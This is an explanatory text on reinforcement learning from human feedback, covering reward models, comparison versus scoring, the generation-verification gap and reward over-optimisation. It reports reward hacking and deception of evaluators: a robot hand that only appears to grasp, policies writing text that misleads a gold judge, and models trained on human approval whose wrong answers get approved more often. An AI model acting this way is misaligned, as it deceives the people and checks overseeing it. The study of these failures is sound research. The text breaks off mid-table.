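The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives every item a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

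$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

For a clip, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards for each step. Elo ratings in chess are similar in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

| Score difference | Probability of preferring the higher-scoring item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
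| 3 | 95% |

Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit both percentages and predict that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would fit equally well, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

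To fit the reward model, training minimises

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{choices}}\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$$

If the model scores clip A one point above clip B, it gives A a 0.73 probability of being picked. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and 1.31 if they pick B. The size of the gradient on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the clip that wasn't picked, so it is 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if they pick B. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip and moves the two scores closer together.

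People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. If the clips' scores differed by 10, one slip would add a loss of 10 and distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from a slip to about 3.

The formula also assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's preferences. If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores fits all three results. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, A and B get equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference.

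### Robots and games without a score

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the policy and used only to measure the result. They then tried it on behaviours that had no existing reward.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, but often below training on the game's score |
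| Repeated backflips | 900 | Landed upright each time |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Succeeded |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time |

People typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips, and the 900 backflip comparisons took less than an hour. In that time, according to OpenAI, the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours. People saw very little of what the policies did. In the Atari runs, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.6%.

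In some cases, a reward learned from people's choices worked better than the original. The game Enduro gives points for passing cars, which a policy seldom manages by random exploration. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm. In a task with a four-legged robot, raters were instructed to prefer clips where it stood upright. Their choices worked better than choices computed from the true reward, even though that reward already included a bonus for staying upright. The raters in effect supplied a shaped reward, without anyone having to design its terms.

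The small differences between human and computed choices are less reliable because each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves on two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours.

With human feedback, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping between blocks, perhaps because short clips of it are confusing. In Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training led the reward model to learn only part of the goal. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Fresh comparisons during training helped, probably because a policy that hardly ever scores gives raters few clips of scoring to prefer.

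OpenAI describes a different failure, in which the raters were fooled. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

### Comparing or scoring?

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also tested both kinds of data with computed feedback, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies a lot, but neither kind was consistently better on Atari games.

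*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated a number for each item, such as a person's age, and the others said which of two items had the higher number. To compare the two groups' error rates, the researchers counted whichever item a worker in the first group had given the higher number as that worker's pick. The table shows five of the seven tasks.

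| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Taglines have no right answer, so the errors in the last row are disagreements between workers. Comparing was faster and more accurate in all seven experiments, though part of the time saved may come from workers giving one answer per pair instead of one per item. People don't seem to compare things by first scoring each one in their heads, because then asking for the scores should have been at least as accurate.

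A comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits. Shah and colleagues prove that comparisons give better final estimates only if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Comparisons also have an advantage over ratings in matters of taste. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, where 1 means that they all rank the paintings identically. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers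 of each.

Comparisons within a set of paintings can't show whether the best one is good, or how it compares with paintings from another set. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings and set the scale with a few ratings that the experts agreed on. A missing zero point matters less for training a policy with GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, than for deciding whether the outputs are good enough to release.

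Language models used as judges can also be more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judge models assessed advice on two qualities. They agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better in 87.7% of cases when they compared each piece with a human reference answer, and in 74.6% when they scored each piece on its own. Reaching the same reliability took about seven scores per answer but fewer than two comparisons. For overall quality, though, separate scores were fairly reliable.

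In one experiment, however, ratings worked better than comparisons. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, taught the same simulated robot to backflip using 350 human judgements. In eight seconds, a policy trained on comparisons did one backflip, while a policy trained on ratings of how closely its movements matched a video of a backflip did two. The rater could see the video each time, so each rating was really a comparison with a fixed example, and the result mainly suggests that a good example helps.

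### When comparing is easier

Comparing works best when people can see the quality in the output itself. They can tell from a two-second clip whether a robot is upright, but not from a page of dietary advice how it will affect the reader's health. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives two more examples of hard comparisons. Someone who doesn't know a programming language may judge code by its style, and someone comparing two answers full of factual claims may miss the one that is false.

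Comparing outputs also helps when people know what they want but can't put it into words. The backflip formula that OpenAI's staff spent two hours on multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor based on height and two other measurements. It produced backflips, but none of its terms described what made one look graceful. A rater can prefer the more graceful backflip without explaining why it looks better.

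People may also agree on which output is better but score on different scales. Suppose a lenient teacher would give two essays 7 and 8, and a strict teacher would give them 4 and 5. If the lenient teacher marks only the worse essay and the strict teacher marks only the better one, the worse essay gets the higher score, 7 against 5. Asking each teacher to compare both essays avoids this.

Finally, the goal may depend on a whole sequence. In a double backflip, the robot has to turn twice before it lands. A person watching a clip can count the turns, but a reward based only on the robot's current position and movement can't depend on how many it has already made. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave their reward model the preceding steps as well, and let it give some moments more weight than others. A robot learned to do double backflips with this reward model and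 300 human comparisons, but not with a reward model that scored each step on its own.

The same change helped with simpler goals. On four tasks where a robot had to navigate a maze, the policy trained with the new reward model averaged 49 points, compared with 20 for the step-by-step reward model and 59 for the task's own reward. An expert gets about 100. Kim and colleagues also found that people's choices often differed from those of a program that added up the task's reward. In one example, the person took into account which way the robot was heading, which the program's total didn't reflect. Experiments that use computed choices in place of human ones may therefore be misleading.

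### Summaries and instructions

From 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Their reward model was a language model whose last layer was changed to output one number for a whole summary. They then trained the policy to raise this number, with a KL penalty that also kept its summaries similar to those the reward model had learned from.

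In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred a summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to one a person had written for the same post. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from example summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from models trained this way writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their results by only about 5 percentage points.

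The reward model also detected errors that ROUGE misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, as in the earlier example of the council and the residents, the larger of their two main reward models scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But its scores favoured longer summaries more than people's judgments did, and training too hard against an earlier version eventually made the summaries worse.

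The project took thousands of hours of raters' time, so Stiennon and colleagues couldn't also collect a similar number of high-quality example summaries. They therefore don't know whether the same effort spent on examples would have worked as well.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything users asked for. They trained their models, called InstructGPT, in three stages.

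1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on the rankings. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, because each answer forms a pair with every other.
3. The model from the first stage trained on the reward model's scores, again with a KL penalty.

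Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters.

Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so part of what the reward model learned was noise. The preferences it learned from also came from a small group. When the researchers tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%. But all the contractors came from the same suppliers and worked on similar tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the preferences of people in general.

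Ouyang and colleagues also showed why a checker wouldn't have been enough. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, which are fairly easy to score automatically. About 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, made RLHF widely known.

### What human feedback costs

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, which was comparable to the $25 cost of computing. The summary project's 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours, or roughly two minutes or more each. Raters had to read a post and two summaries instead of glancing at two clips, and the researchers trained and monitored them throughout.

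*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the cost of a small contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks. Developers often have to discard part of the early batches. The data can also go out of date because, as in Pong, the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the current model or a closely related one, so a new model may need new comparisons. Many teams avoid the expense by using a language model's judgements or a reward model that someone else has trained.

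### Preference training in 2026

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Lambert divides the work into three parts: learning from example answers, which teaches the model to follow instructions; preference training, which mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to measure; and RLVR. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the balance between these parts changed. The InstructGPT recipe was standard in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, open recipes commonly used direct preference optimization (DPO) followed by RLVR. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale training on reasoning central, and in 2026 some developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

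Developers often leave out preference training when a program can check every answer. *What Broke & Why* explains that preference training improves a model's taste but does little for correctness. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses RLVR alone because every training prompt had a programmatic check and a reward model's noise could have drowned out the signal.

A general assistant usually needs rewards from both a checker and a reward model. Combining them takes some care because a reward model's scale is arbitrary. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on both and divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the checker's.

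*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended requests but uses no new human judgements. Its developers took prompts from an older public collection of human preferences, ignored the recorded choices and scored the policy's answers with a publicly available reward model. They had also tried a more varied set of prompts, but these were hard for the reward model to score reliably. During training on them, the reward rose only slowly, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

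## Is judging an answer really easier than producing one?

RLHF depends on the ability of people, and of the reward models trained on their choices, to recognise outputs better than those the policy usually produces. The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. The gap is large for some tasks and absent for others, and for some tasks judging an output is harder than producing one.

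In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives examples of tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, about as hard, or harder. Solving a sudoku means trying many numbers against several constraints, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, because the obvious check is to add them again. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes a moment to propose but years to test. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it. Wei uses these examples to argue that AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easy to verify.

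### Preparing the check in advance

A developer can make answers easier to judge than to produce by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition mathematics problem in seconds, whereas checking the final answer without one is almost as hard as solving the problem, as the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* points out. A test suite similarly makes code easier to check. If someone spends an hour solving a problem and training then compares 1,000 rollouts with the answer, that hour comes to 3.6 seconds per rollout.

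Some answer keys help only partly. Wei's example is a request to name a Dutch footballer. A grader can use a list of famous players to confirm many correct answers, but a name that isn't on the list may still be right.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that can judge single answers can also list all the correct ones. In one test, models saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses right answers or accepts wrong ones. From the smallest model to the largest, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

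The difference was larger for code. Models that judged programs fairly well, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The test inputs were useful, but the expected outputs were often wrong. When Chen and colleagues replaced those outputs with the results of running a correct program, they got 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. So writing a good test suite may require someone to have solved the task first.

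The models wrote these keys without reasoning first. Letting a stronger model reason closed the gap on word lists, but reasoning didn't reliably fix the test suites.

### The gap in language models

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between producing an answer and judging it. Sudoku has a computational gap, because finding the solution takes more computation than checking it. The gap is factual when a name is easier to recognise than to recall, and aesthetic when a reader can recognise brilliant prose without being able to write it.

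Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on sentences stating invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other facts, they kept the ability to confirm it longer than the ability to produce it. But when the researchers changed an answer and trained on the new version, the models produced only the new answer while accepting both as correct. So a judge that quickly learns to recognise right answers may still accept wrong ones.

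Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured an aesthetic gap in short stories. They define the gap as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Q(\text{the model's own pick from } N \text{ attempts})\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Q(\text{one attempt})\,]$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the story. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, preferred these picks to single attempts more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for one half that size. Since $Q$ here is another model's opinion, some of the gap could come from tastes that the two models share.

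Producing answers and judging them also seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to check its own answers made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems didn't make it better at checking its answers.

### Why should a separate judge help?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle about training a judge first and then training the policy on its scores, which seems natural if judging is easier. The judge, or reward model, learns about people's preferences only from their recorded choices, and it may lose some of that information. New outputs from the policy add nothing about those preferences, because the reward model scores them, not a person. DPO skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the same choices, so it ought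 to do at least as well.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Suppose there are only two possible summaries, A and B, and people prefer A 75% of the time.

- **Fitting the policy directly.** The policy's log-probabilities serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry model. The best fit makes A three times as likely as B, so the policy writes A 75% of the time.
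- **Training a judge first.** The reward model scores A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1. Training then maximises the expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for varied outputs. The best policy gives each summary a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which again makes A three times as likely as B.

The proof covers any number of outputs and any amount of data. It assumes that optimisation is perfect and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of scores. Developers usually build both from the same network, which makes the second assumption more plausible. A similar result holds with a KL penalty, as long as the network can represent the best policy.

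### The summarisation experiments

In practice, training through a judge works better than training directly on human choices. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's earlier project, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Both methods used the same starting model, human choices, DPO update and settings. The direct method trained the policy on the human choices. The other trained a reward model on those choices, used it to rank 25 of the policy's own summaries for each post, and then trained the policy on the best and worst of each 25.

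With GPT-4o as the evaluator, training through a judge beat direct training by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. It even improved a policy that had already been trained directly, without any new human choices. Swamy and colleagues then examined several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own outputs is more useful | The feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same human choices |
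| Direct training fails to keep the policy near its starting model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the difference remained |
| Extra outputs make the search easier | Nearly tripling the data in the second stage barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still improved a directly trained policy when all the summaries came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

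Some of these factors may still contribute. The evidence suggests only that none of them accounts for the whole difference.

### How a simple judge narrows the search

The remaining explanation is that a good judge can be much simpler than a good policy. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze, where a judge needs to learn only that a route should reach the goal without going through a wall. It can learn this from a modest variety of good and bad routes. A policy has to learn which way to go from every square, so in a maze of 400 squares it would have to learn 400 choices of direction from the comparisons.

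Suppose the comparisons cover only half of the 400 squares. Direct training can then produce a policy that goes the right way in those squares but wanders in the others, because the data doesn't penalize wandering there. That policy isn't the best one under the simple rule, so training against a judge that has learned the rule would favour the right direction in every square.

In general, the first stage finds a simple judge that fits people's choices, and the second looks for the best policy under that judge. The search therefore covers only policies that are best under some simple judge, while direct training has to consider all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, direct training restricted to this smaller set would give the same result as using a judge. This explains how a judge can help even though it adds no data. Favouring simple judges amounts to assuming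 that preferences follow a simple rule, and if they do, fewer comparisons are needed.

The reward model is as large as the policy, so it could also represent complicated rules. Swamy and colleagues rely on research suggesting that neural networks tend to learn simple functions when these fit the data. In their experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. That suggests judging these summaries is fairly simple.

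If the explanation is right, a judge should stop helping when judging an answer is no simpler than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing so little takes almost no planning. Adding the judge stage to direct training raised the win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
- **ROUGE-L in place of preferences.** This version of ROUGE counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference. A perfect judge would have to know every reference summary, and a policy that knew them could simply copy them. The judge stage gave no improvement, although another round of direct training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

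Both results fit the prediction, though two-word summaries may also leave little room for any method to improve. All these experiments used summaries and one family of fairly small models.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for part of the explanation. In its example, the true reward depends on only $k$ of an output's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of direct training is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward model trained to pick out a few important features can reduce it to roughly $k\log d/n$. If five of 1,000 features matter, these are $1{,}000/n$ and about $35/n$, leaving out constants. The paper also shows that direct training has the advantage when the reward model can't represent people's true preferences but the policy can represent the best behaviour, because going through the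 reward model can then only lose information.

### Learning to judge without learning to produce

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge. Its score for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, called the implicit reward, is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

so an output scores well if training has made it more likely. These scores usually rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model does, even when both come from the same network and data. Swamy and colleagues put this down to the policy having to learn something more complicated.

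Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that such a judge can rank answers perfectly without being able to produce right ones, which challenges the idea that it is worse because it must also learn to generate. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer once in a billion attempts, and training triples that probability while leaving the wrong answers almost unchanged. The right answer now scores $\beta\ln 3$ and every wrong answer about 0, so the judge always ranks the right answer first, but the trained model still produces it only three times in a billion attempts.

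They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit judge ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. The policy that served as the implicit judge didn't produce a single valid route.

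Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy to wording instead. Making one answer more likely raises the probability of its specific words, which can lower the score of an answer that means the same thing in different words. In one experiment, they trained an implicit judge and a separate reward model to prefer answers expressing agreement to ones expressing disagreement. Both were perfect on the original answers, but on paraphrases the implicit judge was right only about 2% of the time, while the reward model stayed perfect. Implicit judges did as well as separate reward models or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics.

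This weakens one part of Swamy and colleagues' account. Sensitivity to wording could cause the lower accuracy of implicit judges, so that lower accuracy is no longer good evidence that learning to judge is easier than learning to produce. The same sensitivity might also help explain the ROUGE-L result, since it should do less harm when the score depends on exact words.

Razin and colleagues didn't test the separate claim that a judge narrows the search for a policy. Their Hamiltonian result is compatible with that claim, because direct training produced an excellent judge but a useless policy. That policy found no valid routes to reinforce, so a second stage of training might not have fixed it.

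### When judging is harder

For some problems, producing an answer is trivial but judging one is impossible in general. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

One reply is that the "hello" program is also easy to judge. The hard cases are obscure programs, and someone who wants a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so. Asking the producer for evidence also makes judging easier. For example, it is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and produce 8,633, a number with exactly two prime factors. Someone who sees only 8,633 has to find the factors to check this, which becomes extremely hard for numbers with hundreds of digits. If the producer also provides the factors, checking is easy again.

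Rejecting unclear cases works less well against an adversary, who can make a bad output look clearly good. The adversary needs only one bad output to pass, so the judge has to be right about every output it might receive. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes a similar difference in formal languages, where a program that analyses sentences has to handle any sentence it is given, but a program that generates them may be able to choose which ones to produce. In software, a reviewer has to examine every line because an attacker can hide a flaw in any one of them.

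Once someone points out a security flaw, others can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. A second AI system could therefore search for flaws and leave people the easier job of checking what it finds. But confirming and fixing those flaws doesn't show that none remain. Few known flaws are hard to recognise, but this is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, because people would tend to miss them. A better test is to look for flaws that take experts ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in software where an attack can eventually show whether the flaw is real.

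Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as an adversary, even though nobody intends to deceive the judge. It produced the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, even though the people judging it could have recognised a real grasp. A gap measured on a model's ordinary outputs, as in the short-story experiment, therefore doesn't show that the judge will stay reliable during training.

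### Why P and NP don't settle the question

People often support the claim that judging is easier with an analogy from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a large sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a completed grid proves that it does and is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

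NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so it can't show that most tasks are easy to check. Even for problems in NP, a "no" answer may be hard to check. For example, a working attack proves that a program has a flaw, but there may be no short proof that a program has none.

The theory also needs an exact definition of a right answer. Someone choosing a refrigerator could easily score every model in the shop and buy the best if they had a formula for how good each one is. The hard part is knowing what to put in the formula, and it is also hard to specify what makes a summary good.

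A check can also be fast to run but hard to learn. A computer can compare a password with the stored one almost instantly, but a thousand examples of rejected passwords would hardly help anyone recognise the right one. P and NP concern computing time on the hardest cases, while Swamy and colleagues need a judge that can be learned from few comparisons.

If difficulty means the length of the shortest program rather than computing time, judging can even be harder than producing. *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that adding a short loop turns any judge into a producer: the loop tries every possible answer until one passes, however long that takes. Turning a producer into a judge isn't as easy, because the producer may generate only some of the right answers. For example, a program asked to name a Dutch footballer can always answer "Johan Cruyff", but a program that judges such answers must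 also recognize every other Dutch footballer.

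## How far can a learned judge be optimised, and do written criteria help?

When a policy trains against a learned judge, the judge's score and true quality rise together at first. Later the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, much as DeepSeek found with its reward model for helpfulness. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is one reason developers keep RLHF runs short.

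### Where quality peaks

Finding the peak takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judges. This "gold" judge picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those preferences, optimised a policy against each one, and used the gold judge to score the policy's outputs.

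They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the small judge scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

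Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon the judge's errors offset this gain. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at $d=4$. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

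The fall in true quality probably comes from outputs unlike those the judge learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall. If true quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, answers that score 2 points above average are typically 1 point better than average. True quality then rises half as much as the score, but it never goes down.

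Larger reward models had a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the outputs at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

Methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model, can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

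### More comparisons and larger judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $\sigma$ is how much the quality of answers varies, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the most a judge can do with them is identify the best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $N$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln(pM)$, moving the policy further can't add anything and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

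To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether the same law holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy.

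Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test of reinforcement learning with language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which marked answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller models to predict its marks, then used these models as judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

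When the judges gave a mark straight away, every policy ended up over-optimised. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally delayed the decline in gold score and raised its peak. By the end, most policies got the top mark from their own judge, but their gold scores had collapsed. A KL penalty didn't prevent this.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a mark learned to avoid the task and write text that the gold judge overrated. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so the problem seemed solved until Liu and colleagues read the outputs. One policy used this trick consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against it didn't help.

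The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, so the scores alone would have made the training look like a great success. On the creative-writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
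| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising, through outputs that misled the gold judge |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising, in the same way |

An agreement score of 100 is perfect. Agreement didn't predict the outcome, since the 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge did. A likely explanation is that judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its blind spots, so whatever worked on one worked on the other. The reasoning judges also took up as many GPUs as the policy's own training.

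This problem affects research on over-optimisation in general. A gold judge is another model, and a policy may learn to exploit its errors too, so a rising gold score is good evidence of improvement only if somebody also reads the outputs.

### When people approve wrong answers

People also make mistakes, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn some of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training on a reward based on human judgement makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot.

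- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run their own tests.

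Each reading model trained on one of two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
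|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
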